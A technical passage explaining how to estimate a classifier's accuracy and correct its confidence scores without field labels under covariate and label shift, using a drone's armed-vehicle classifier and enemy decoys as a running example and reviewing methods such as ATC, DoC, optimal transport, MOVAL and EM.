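Changes in the inputs are often easy to detect, but they don't reliably show whether the model's scores are still right. If an engineer expects about 50 tank-like images in every 100, based on the test, and finds 26 in the field, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet if the change is a covariate shift, the displayed score of 0.90 is still right. The decoys, however, halve the right score without changing the inputs.

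In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how shifts in 14 datasets affected the accuracy of models that classify rows of a table. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 shifts were not harmful by this definition. On one of these seven datasets, which was about incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Even so, 12 of the 15 existing detectors they tested raised an alarm in almost every trial.

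Their own detector, designed to respond to harm, raised no alarm on the income data but raised one almost every time on a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. They explain why some false alarms are unavoidable. If the chance of each label given each input stays the same, accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region of inputs where the model tends to make mistakes. A detector that uses only inputs also responds to movement elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure label shift and concept shift from the detector's scope, so it is not meant to find decoys, however well it works.

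Some changes are both visible in unlabelled data and harmful to accuracy. In 2026, Russia began painting bright stripes on military vehicles to confuse AI classifiers. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys says the stripes make the vehicles look unlike the images the classifier learned from. An input monitor should detect such vehicles if they are common enough, but measuring how many the classifier gets wrong would require labels.

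An alarm is therefore a reason to look for labels, but it doesn't show how much to lower the score. Leest and colleagues note that companies still use measures of input change in place of measures of performance, although the two are only weakly correlated.

### What outside knowledge can justify

The covariate shift assumption is easiest to defend when the image shows what decides the label. If "armed" means having a gun on the roof, a sharp picture of a roof gun means the same thing in a valley as in a desert. The assumption is harder to defend when the deciding feature is hidden, like explosives inside a drone or weapons under a tarpaulin. It also covers only the kinds of image in the reference data. Humphreys points out in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that training data are unlikely to include zebra-striped trucks. Engineers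 have no earlier probability to carry over for these trucks.

Sensor physics can support the assumption of label shift. The same camera, at the same height and in the same light, should produce similar images of the same type of vehicle. A new camera or new camouflage undermines this argument, as do decoys, which make the "other" class look more tank-like than before.

Engineers can relax the label-shift assumption a little. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the appearance of every class change by a common factor. Haze might do this if it made clear pictures rarer in the same proportion for armed vehicles and others. The field distribution is still identifiable under some further conditions. Decoys break this weaker assumption too, because they change how only one class looks.

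Intelligence about the enemy's forces can help to choose between the assumptions. In the example, covariate shift implies that 31% of the vehicles are armed and label shift implies 20%, so an independent estimate of 20% would favour label shift. It can also reveal decoys. If real armed vehicles look as they did in the test and a share $\pi$ of all vehicles is armed, the right score for a tank-like image is

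$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.26}.$$

At $\pi$ = 0.20, this gives a score of 0.69. If reliable intelligence puts the armed share at only 10%, the right score is 0.35, and decoys could explain why so many vehicles still look like tanks. The estimate of the armed share has to be precise, though, because a range of 15 to 25% gives scores from 0.52 to 0.87.

The estimate also has to describe the vehicles that the drone sees. The Associated Press reported that one Russian factory was making about 40 unarmed drones a day and 10 armed ones. If the drones in the air had the same mix, a drone tracked on radar would have a 20% chance of being armed. The estimate that decoys made up "more than half" of the drones over Ukraine is consistent with an armed share of 20%, but also with one close to 50%.

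Knowledge of enemy practice can rule decoys in or out, but it goes out of date. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Shahed attack drones carrying air-to-air missiles first appeared in late 2025 and that Russia later began fitting mock-ups instead, so a visible missile is no longer reliable evidence of a real one. The Gerbera drone began as a cheap decoy, but Ukraine's military intelligence now describes an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead, according to Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. A rule that treats everything resembling a Gerbera as harmless would now be dangerous.

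Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, gives a pilot's account of both problems from the 1999 war in Kosovo. Decoys multiplied as the war went on, and the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. On one mission, after hearing that another crew had found armoured vehicles hidden in a large building, he saw heavy tracks near a village leading from freshly dug earthworks to a barn, and inferred that it held military vehicles too. When he returned in 2010 to some of the sites he had attacked, witnesses confirmed his reports of targets he had seen himself, but not his report of the one he had inferred.

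### Are real shifts milder than the worst case?

Han and colleagues do not claim their worst case occurs in every deployment, and there is some evidence that hidden changes are often limited. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined two projects that ran the same studies at many sites, and compared the shift in participants' measured characteristics with the shift in outcomes that those characteristics did not explain. On the measures it used, the visible shift was usually at least as large as the hidden one. If this held for the drone, engineers could use the change in the images to put an upper limit on how much the relationship between image and label had changed.

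Perfect decoys are also expensive, and the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* advises the US Army to use "good enough" ones instead. These may show signs of being fake. In January 2026, a Russian drone hit what some Russians took for a Ukrainian F-16, but the drone's video showed that it was a mock-up, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026). A decoy needs to fool only the sensor in use, so a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, may expose one that looks perfect on video.

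But the sites in *Beyond Reweighting* had no opponent trying to keep the visible shift small while making the hidden one large, as a good decoy does. The records also don't show that decoys are always rare. According to *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999), NATO found that of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns in Kosovo, 19 were duplicates, nine had hit decoys and 60 could not be confirmed. Even if every confirmed strike hit a real vehicle, decoys could account for 6 to 43% of the 162 distinct reports, depending on how many of the 60 unconfirmed strikes hit decoys.

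An upper limit on the number of decoys is easier to defend than an exact figure, but it gives a range of scores instead of one. If engineers see 26% tank-like images and cannot tell covariate shift from label shift, the right score could be 0.69 or 0.90. If decoys might also have replaced some of the armed vehicles, the right score could be as low as 0.62 for a limit of one tenth replaced, or 0.35 for a limit of half.

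## How well do methods that estimate accuracy without labels work?

Label-free accuracy estimation, also called unsupervised accuracy estimation, uses the trained model, labelled reference data and unlabelled field data to estimate the share of the model's field answers that are right. No method works under every kind of shift, so a method's value depends on its assumptions and on how close its estimates came to the accuracy researchers measured with held-back labels.

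### Four estimates from the same scores

The simplest methods use only the confidence scores. As an invented example, suppose the drone's classifier correctly labels 900 of its developers' 1,000 reference images, and a unit then collects 1,000 images in the field.

| Score range | Mean score | Reference images | Right | Field images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 0.64 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 240 |
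| 0.70–0.95 | 0.90 | 300 | 264 (88%) | 400 |
| 0.95–1.00 | 0.99 | 600 | 576 (96%) | 360 |

Average confidence uses the mean field score as the estimated accuracy. If $s_i$ is the score of field image $i$ and there are $n$ images, the estimate is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

The estimate here is 87%. It is right if the field scores are calibrated on average, but the engineer is trying to find out whether they are. The mean reference score was 0.928 although only 90% of the answers were right, so the scores were slightly too high even before fielding.

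Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this known gap. It starts from the reference accuracy and subtracts the fall in the mean score:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{DoC}} = A_{\text{ref}} - (\bar{s}_{\text{ref}} - \bar{s}_{\text{field}}).$$

This gives 0.900 − (0.928 − 0.870), or about 84%. The method assumes the scores are too high by the same amount in the field as in the test. If the model becomes more overconfident under shift, as image classifiers did under cloud, the estimate is too high.

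Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts low scores instead of averaging all of them. The engineer first finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of reference scores below it equals the reference error rate. The estimated field accuracy is then the share of field scores at or above $t$:

$$P_{\text{ref}}(s < t) = 1 - A_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{ATC}} = P_{\text{field}}(s \ge t).$$

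The classifier got 10% of the reference images wrong, and 10% of the reference scores are below 0.70, so the threshold $t$ is 0.70. In the field, 24% of the scores are below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 76%.

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when many of the answers below the threshold are right. Of the 100 reference answers below 0.70, 60 were right, and of the 900 above it, 60 were wrong. These two numbers match because the engineer chose the threshold so that the number of answers below it equalled the total number of wrong answers. The field estimate is right only if the two numbers match there too. They would still match if, for example, the field data contained 120 right answers below 0.70 and 120 wrong ones above it, even if 16% of the answers above the threshold were then wrong, compared with 7% in the test. ATC can therefore be right even if high scores have become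 less reliable, which may be one reason why it often does better than DoC.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple two-class model where the classifier relies partly on an unreliable clue. For the drone, the clue might be a dust cloud that usually accompanied armed vehicles in the test but often accompanies other vehicles in the field. ATC's estimate stays correct no matter how often the clue is wrong, but ATC can overestimate accuracy if the clearest examples of each class disappear from the field data.

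Importance weighting keeps the reference accuracy of each score range and changes only how much each range counts. If $q_b$ is the share of field scores in range $b$ and $a_b$ is the share of reference answers in that range that were right, then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{IW}} = \sum_b q_b\, a_b.$$

In the example, this is 0.24 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.88 + 0.36 × 0.96, or 84%. The method assumes that an answer with a given score is as likely to be right in the field as in the test. Engineers can weight by features of the images instead of scores, as in the music-subscriber experiment. Garg and colleagues found that the result of weighting by score could depend heavily on how many score ranges they used and where they set the boundaries.

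The four methods' accuracy estimates for the same images range from 76% to 87%, and only labels could show which is closest to the true accuracy. In the earlier decoy example, where accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, DoC, ATC and importance weighting would all still have estimated 90%.

### Comparing the model with other models

Another family of methods estimates error from the disagreement between models. Engineers train the same network twice with different random settings and run both versions on the field data. The share of images on which the two disagree is the estimated error rate.

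With two classes, exactly one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree. If each is wrong on a share $e$ of the images and both are wrong together on a share $c$, they disagree on

$$2(e - c)$$

of the images. This equals the error rate $e$ only if $c = e/2$, which means that the models have half of their errors in common. Suppose instead that each is wrong on 30% of the images and both are wrong on 27%. They disagree on only 6%, so the estimated accuracy is 94% when the true figure is 70%.

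Models with the same design and training data are likely to make many of the same mistakes, especially under shift. If one classifies a decoy as a tank, the others probably will too. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* warns that such correlated errors make a radar detector look more accurate than it is.

Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a larger collection of models. Engineers measure how often each pair of models agrees on the reference data and in the field, then plot one rate against the other. If the points lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale, engineers assume that the models' accuracies follow the same line and use it to convert a model's known reference accuracy into an estimate of its field accuracy. This estimate can be wrong if accuracy follows a different line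 from agreement, even when the agreement points lie close to a straight line.

One way to reduce shared errors is to use a second model with different training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the fielded model's probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions from many sources. They first choose a temperature that makes CLIP's probabilities resemble those of the fielded model, because CLIP's raw probabilities are almost equal across the classes. For each image, they average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. Their method, FRAP, measures how closely the fielded model agrees with this average and, much like ATC, applies a threshold fitted on reference data.

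Across 18 datasets, FRAP's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the best older method. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP, the general-purpose outside model that FRAP uses, with SigLIP, the error rose to 7.32 points, so the choice of outside model affected the error more than the choice between the two methods. The outside model receives the same picture as the model being checked, so a visually perfect decoy could fool both.

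### Comparing the answers with an expected class mix

A classifier that labels almost every vehicle "other" with high scores will have high average confidence. But if the unit knows that half the vehicles are armed, many of those labels must be wrong. Optimal transport uses the expected class mix to estimate accuracy. It matches the model's outputs to a list of labels with that mix, choosing the pairs that require the least total change.

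Suppose the drone sees ten vehicles and labels two "armed" and eight "other", each with a probability of 0.9. Average confidence estimates an error rate of 10%. If the reference mix was half armed, the transport method must distribute five "armed" labels and five "other" labels. It gives two of the "armed" labels to the vehicles that the model called "armed", at a cost of 0.1 each. The other three must go to vehicles that the model called "other", at a cost of 0.9 each. The remaining five vehicles receive "other" at a cost of 0.1. The average cost is

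$$\frac{7 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 0.9}{10} = 0.34,$$

so the estimated error rate is 34%. If half of the vehicles really are armed, the model must have made at least three mistakes, so this is far more plausible than 10%.

The radar study calls this method probabilistic optimal transport (POT). It uses the same distance as confidence optimal transport (COT), which other researchers had already applied to images. A thresholded version, TPOT, uses the share of costs that reach a threshold instead of their average. Engineers set the threshold so that this share matches the known error rate on reference data. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the ten costs above would count, so the estimated error rate would be 30%.

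Other measures combine confidence with the spread of answers across classes but do not directly estimate accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare 12 label-free measures, several of them calculated from the prediction matrix, a table $P$ with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each of $k$ classes. Their most consistent measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which they scale as

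$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\, n}}.$$

For 100 images and two classes, this score equals 1 if the model gives each class a probability of 1 for 50 of the images. It falls to 0.71 if the model gives "other" a probability of 1 for every image, and to 0.50 if it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image. Average confidence would be 1 in the first two cases.

Engineers have to convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, because a norm of 0.71 does not mean 71% accuracy. To do this, they fit a line relating the norm to known accuracy on labelled datasets with different degrees of shift, which they can make by blurring or otherwise corrupting reference images. They then use the line to estimate accuracy on the field data. This assumes that the same relationship holds in the field, even though they fitted the line mostly to artificially corrupted images.

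The same limitation applies to the measure proposed in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024). The method gives each field image a provisional label, which is the model's own answer if its score is high and a random class otherwise. It then calculates how much one training step on these labels would change the network's last layer. A larger change tends to go with lower accuracy. The paper judges the measure by its correlation with accuracy, so a good result does not show how many percentage points an estimate would be off.

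### Results on images and text since 2022

In their original tests, Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four older methods on images and text. They fitted a temperature on the reference data, then calculated the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. Four of their datasets show how much the results varied.

| Field data | Average confidence | DoC | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
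|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| New kinds of living thing, 17 classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| New kinds of object, 26 classes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best on all four, but it beat DoC by less than two points on the satellite images. Its errors were much larger when a familiar class contained unfamiliar members. This would happen to the drone if the enemy introduced a type of armed vehicle that was missing from the reference data. An estimate of 76% with a typical error of 11 to 18 points would be little help to a commander deciding whether to trust the classifier.

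Garg and colleagues also tried to improve DoC by fitting a line on labelled examples of other shifts. On the dataset of living things, this reduced DoC's error for new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still higher than ATC's error of 10.2 points without any such fitting.

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) go further in learning from past shifts. They train a separate program to estimate accuracy, using a pool of models whose accuracy on many labelled datasets is known. For images, they use a generator to change the lighting, surfaces, camera, background or weather while keeping the class the same. The program summarises each model's behaviour in a short list of numbers, which lets it adapt to models outside the pool. This could suit a defence ministry with many tested models, but the generated shifts would need to resemble those in the field. Because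 the edits preserve the label, the program gets no training on cases where a decoy replaces a real vehicle.

ATC was not the best method on every dataset. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found that it had an average error of 1.3 points on a new collection of small photographs, compared with 3.0 for COT and 4.8 for average confidence. But on one set of Amazon reviews, ATC was the worst of the five older methods they tested, with an error of 5.9 points, compared with about 2.1 for both DoC and importance weighting. Garg and colleagues had found ATC to be the best method on Amazon reviews, so the ranking can differ even on the same general kind of data.

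Liu and colleagues' method, ALSA, uses logits instead of probabilities. Converting logits to probabilities with softmax discards some information, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA learns which regions of logit space contain mostly right or mostly wrong reference answers, then uses the location of each field answer's logits to estimate the chance that the answer is right. Its two versions had errors of about 1 point on those Amazon reviews, but on corrupted photographs in 100 classes they were off by 6.6 and 7.3 points, while COT was off by 2.4.

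Deng and colleagues found that measures that also consider the spread of answers tracked accuracy more closely. They compared methods by $R^2$, the share of the variation in true accuracy that a fitted line explains. Across four groups of image tests, the average $R^2$ was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.97 for COT, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. ATC's result also depended on the network. For the ConvNeXt network on corrupted photographs, its $R^2$ was only 0.41, while the nuclear norm's was 0.97.

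These measures may be more useful for choosing between models than for estimating the accuracy of one, because a buyer who wants the best of several classifiers only needs to rank them correctly. Deng and colleagues ranked 45 models that detect tumours in tissue images, using unlabelled images from outside the models' original conditions. The rank correlation with the models' true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm but 0.11 for ATC. On a new collection of everyday photographs, the correlations were 0.94 for the nuclear norm and 0.99 for ATC.

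The results of all these tests depend on which shifts the researchers chose. Leest and colleagues point out that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about the source of the change. Blurred photographs are easy to produce in large numbers, and their correct labels remain known. But a low average error in estimating accuracy on them is weak evidence that a method will work when an enemy fields different vehicles.

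### The radar study of November 2026

The most relevant military-style test is of radar for detecting objects at sea. Waves reflect radar signals too, and this changing background, called sea clutter, can hide real targets or look like them. The study used recordings that China's Naval Aviation University made at Yantai over three days in November 2022. The recordings cover two steel buoys and passing cargo ships in seas of varying roughness, and the researchers added a simulated target.

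The recordings form 71 groups, taken an hour apart and each lasting 65.5 seconds. The researchers chose two groups from each of four sea states and trained a separate detector on each of these eight groups. They ran every detector on the 70 groups it had not been trained on and compared each method's estimated error rate with the true one. This produced 560 estimates per method.

Many of the true error rates were low, so an ordinary average would mostly have reflected the easy cases. The researchers instead grouped the cases into intervals by true error rate, averaged the estimation errors within each interval, and gave every interval equal weight. The results below are in percentage points.

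| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Importance weighting | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC, using the highest probability | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The older methods were least reliable when the detector was least accurate, which is when a warning would have mattered most. Their estimates could be reasonably close when the detector made few mistakes. As its true error rate rose, the methods increasingly underestimated it, because the detector kept giving high scores to wrong answers.

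The transport methods did better because the detectors' mistakes changed the mix of their answers. If a detector reports far fewer targets than the assumed mix contains, some of its "clutter" answers must be wrong, however high their scores. The study proves that the gap between the mix of the answers and the true mix is never larger than the true error rate. If the assumed mix is correct, POT's error estimate is always at least half of that gap. Average confidence has no such lower limit, so its error estimate can be close to zero even when the gap is large.

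The results come from real radar clutter, but the size of the advantage may differ in other uses. Each detector trained on data from a single recording of about a minute, whereas developers would probably train a fielded detector on a wider range of seas. The balanced measure also gives the worst cases more weight than an ordinary average would, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for photographs and reviews. In those earlier tests, the same kind of transport calculation had a much smaller advantage over ATC and sometimes did worse.

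### What happens when the share of targets changes?

POT needs the share of each class in the field, which is unknown. The study uses the shares in the reference data instead, assuming that they do not change substantially. None of its reported experiments deliberately changes the share of targets to test this assumption.

The study's own mathematics implies that POT's estimates could go wrong. When a two-class detector gives every answer with a probability of 1, POT's estimated error rate is the difference between the share of targets the detector reports and the share in the reference data. The invented cases below use such a detector, and each percentage is a share of the radar cells, the small areas that the detector classifies one by one.

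| Targets in reference data | Targets in the field | What the detector does | True error rate | POT estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Reports 10%, all correctly | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | Reports 10%, all correctly | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | Reports 10%, all correctly | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | Misses 20% and falsely reports another 20% | 40% | 0% |

When the share of targets stays at 50%, POT gives exactly the right estimate for a detector that misses most of them. If the share falls to 10%, a perfect detector produces the same mix of answers and receives the same estimate. A ceasefire could therefore make a good classifier look very poor. An enemy attack could make a poor one look good, because if targets become five times as common and the detector misses all the extra ones, its answers still have the expected mix and POT estimates no errors.

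POT can also fail when the class mix has not changed, as in the last case, where the missed targets and false reports cancel out. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They say that errors such as "systematic class permutations" may be impossible to identify from the mix of answers alone, and that they have not shown that the error rate can be identified in general.

There is evidence of a similar weakness in images. Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others, while their version of COT still assumed an equal mix. The two measures based on spread, COT and the nuclear norm, became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common. Average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well. A drone that sees one armed vehicle for every nine others would be well within the range where COT and the nuclear norm were less reliable.

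Independent intelligence about the share of armed vehicles could replace the reference mix. It would not need to be perfect, because an error of five points in the assumed share changes POT's result by at most five points. But even with the correct share, POT would not detect errors that cancel out.

### Why an accurate average does not correct the scores

A unit can know the model's overall accuracy exactly and still display the wrong scores, as in the label-shift example. Suppose the drone makes 500 "armed" calls and 500 "other" calls in the field, all with a score of 0.90, and the engineer knows that 76% of the calls are right.

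Lowering every score to 0.76 would be correct if "armed" and "other" calls were right equally often. But if "other" calls were still right 90% of the time and "armed" calls only 62%, the "armed" scores would be 14 points too high and the "other" scores 14 points too low. ATC's threshold does not solve this problem, because many of the answers below it are right.

Estimating each class separately can help. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, do this with a tool called MOVAL. They found that a single temperature could match the overall accuracy of a classifier while leaving it overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL instead fits a separate temperature, DoC correction or ATC threshold for each class that the model can give as its answer. For temperatures, it chooses $T_j$ for class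 $j$ to minimise

$$\left|\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i=j} s_i(T_j) - A_j\right|,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of reference images that the model assigns to class $j$, $s_i(T_j)$ is the rescaled score of image $i$, and $A_j$ is the share of those answers that are right.

The version with thresholds works like ATC but sets a separate threshold for each class. Suppose 85% of the drone's "armed" calls and 95% of its "other" calls were right in the test. The engineer sets one threshold with 15% of the "armed" scores below it and another with 5% of the "other" scores below it. If 40% of the "armed" scores and 8% of the "other" scores fall below their thresholds in the field, the estimated accuracies are 60% and 92%. With 500 calls of each kind, the average is still 76%, but the engineer now has a reason to lower the "armed" scores much more than the "other" scores.

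Li and colleagues tested this approach on two sets of small photographs with many rare classes, each corrupted in 95 ways, and on skin-lesion images from seven sources outside the training data. Using separate thresholds for each class reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. A combination of several methods had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. They chose different combinations for different tasks, so users would also have to decide which methods to combine for a new task.

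The estimates for individual classes were much less accurate. The combined method's average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of a class's members that the model finds) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of answers naming a class that are right). For "armed" calls, an operator most needs to know the precision, because it should equal the average score on those calls. The errors might be smaller for the drone, which has only two classes, whereas one of the test sets had 100. But an error of about 3 points in overall accuracy does not imply a similar error for each kind of answer.

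Changes in the class mix were also a problem. Li and colleagues tested a classifier on images from only the two classes that were rarest in training. Fitting each class separately reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large. The drone could face a similar change in class mix if a rare type of vehicle suddenly became common.

Even a correct accuracy estimate for each class would average over all the scores in that class. If 62% of "armed" calls are right, most of the errors might be among calls scored 0.6 or among calls scored 0.95. ALSA and similar methods produce a probability for each answer, but they learn it from reference data and assume that the same pattern holds in the field.

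Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as a move to a new hospital scanner. They advise users to check that the labels have the same meaning and that the images come from a similar population. A new camera on the drone might meet these conditions, but a new type of enemy vehicle would not. If the relationship between scores and correct answers may have changed more severely, they recommend labelling a small sample from the field to check the estimate and, if necessary, recalibrate.

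## Can confidence scores be corrected without any new labels?

Engineers can correct confidence scores without field labels if they know what kind of shift has occurred. Under label shift, they estimate the new class mix from the model's answers and adjust every score to match. Under covariate shift, they refit the scores on the reference images that most resemble the field images. Both corrections need only labelled reference data and unlabelled field data, but engineers need other evidence to choose between them.

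### Adjusting scores to a new class mix

In the example of the tank-like vehicles, half of the test vehicles were armed, and the share of "armed" calls fell to 26% in the field. Under label shift, the classifier still answers "armed" for 90% of armed vehicles and 10% of others, so the armed share $\pi$ must satisfy $0.90\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi) = 0.26$, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.26 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.20.$$

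The engineer can now adjust the scores. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is armed. Armed vehicles are 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 times as common as in the test, and other vehicles are 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 times as common. The odds therefore fall to 9 × 0.4/1.6 = 2.25 to 1, and the score falls to 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. The same calculation raises the score of an "other" call from 0.90 to 0.97.

With any number of classes, the engineer multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share $q_i$ to its old share $p_i$, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

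$$q(y=i \mid x) = \frac{(q_i/p_i)\; p(y=i \mid x)}{\sum_j (q_j/p_j)\; p(y=j \mid x)}.$$

Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the model's answer. If the model labels a vehicle "armed" with a score of 0.60, the odds are 1.5. The correction lowers them to 0.375, so the label changes to "other" with a score of 0.73.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the estimate of the new shares to many classes. They use the confusion matrix $C$, in which the entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of reference cases that belong to class $j$ and that the model assigns to class $i$. If $\mu$ lists the shares of the model's answers in the field and $w$ lists the ratios $q_i/p_i$, then

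$$\mu = C\,w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

The method needs only the model's answers, so it works even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated. But every class in the field must also appear in the reference data, and the matrix must be invertible. It is not invertible if the model cannot distinguish two of the classes.

When label shift is the only change, the correction can work very well. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) simulated a class whose share rose from 50% to 80%. Scores corrected with estimated ratios were almost identical to those corrected with the true ratios, and both were close to perfectly calibrated.

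The label-shift assumption makes less sense when the inputs cause the outcome. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where today's conditions produce tomorrow's rain. A model that uses road conditions to predict whether a convoy will pass tomorrow would have the same problem.

### Small errors and rare classes

The estimated share depends on rates measured in the reference data, and a small error in them can change a score a lot. Suppose the measured false-alarm rate is 10% but the true rate is 14%. The armed share is then (0.26 − 0.14)/(0.90 − 0.14) = 0.16, and the right score for an "armed" call is 0.55. An engineer using the measured rate would display 0.69. With only 100 unarmed vehicles in the reference data, the standard error of a 10% rate is 3 points, so an error of 4 points would not be unusual.

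Rare classes are harder still. Suppose only 2% of the vehicles in the field are armed and the true false-alarm rate is 8%. The classifier labels 9.6% of vehicles "armed", which is less than the 10% the engineer expects from false alarms alone, so the estimated armed share is negative. Engineers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which lowers every "armed" score to zero even though almost one in five of these labels is correct.

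Lipton and colleagues prove a general limit on the error. With $n$ reference cases, $m$ field images and $k$ classes, there is a constant $K$ such that, with high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{K}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right).$$

$\sigma_{\min}$ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being non-invertible, and it is small for a classifier that often confuses two classes. If the drone's classifier classified 60% of armed vehicles and 40% of others as armed, an error of one percentage point in the field rate would change the estimated share by five points. Collecting more field images reduces only the last term, so even a million of them cannot make up for a small set of reference labels. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) refines an initial guess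 of the ratio in stages to get as much precision as possible from the available data.

### Estimating the mix from the scores themselves

In the confusion matrix, an "armed" call at 0.55 counts the same as one at 0.99. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a method that uses these differences in confidence. It is based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unknown quantities. The engineer starts with the old class shares and averages the model's probabilities over the field images to get new shares. The engineer then adjusts every probability to the new shares and averages again, repeating until the shares stop changing.

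In the drone example, the first average is 0.26 × 0.90 + 0.74 × 0.10 = 0.31. This would be the correct armed share under covariate shift, because the scores are still unadjusted. The next estimates are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21, and they settle at 0.20, which matches the confusion matrix estimate.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different mixes of the two classes and averaged the results over ten runs.

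| True share of the class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods underestimated large changes. At a true share of 10%, a calibrated score of 0.90 should fall to 0.50, but the EM estimate would lower it only to 0.61 and the confusion-matrix estimate to 0.67. These errors had much less effect on accuracy. EM raised it from 90.1% to 93.6%, and the true shares would have raised it to 94.0%. A correction can therefore recover most of the lost accuracy and still leave some scores about 10 points too high.

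### Why the scores need calibrating first

EM treats the model's scores as true probabilities under the reference conditions, so errors in those scores distort the estimated shares. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that temperature scaling often leaves these errors. A single temperature cannot correct a model that gives one class too much probability on average, so they also added a separate constant to each class's logit. With two classes, this amounts to Platt scaling.

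The table shows the median squared error in the estimated ratios on photographs in ten classes, under the most severe of three levels of label shift. Alexandari and colleagues used 8,000 reference images and 8,000 shifted ones. The confusion-matrix method here averages the model's predicted probabilities instead of counting its predicted classes.

| Calibration on reference data | EM | Confusion matrix |
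|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature only | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Temperature and class constants | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

EM did much better than the confusion matrix when the class constants were included, but much worse without them. The benefit of the constants may disappear when there is little data. On 500 images of diabetic patients' eyes, with the share of healthy eyes reduced from 73% to 50%, the error was 0.40 with the constants and 0.35 with no calibration.

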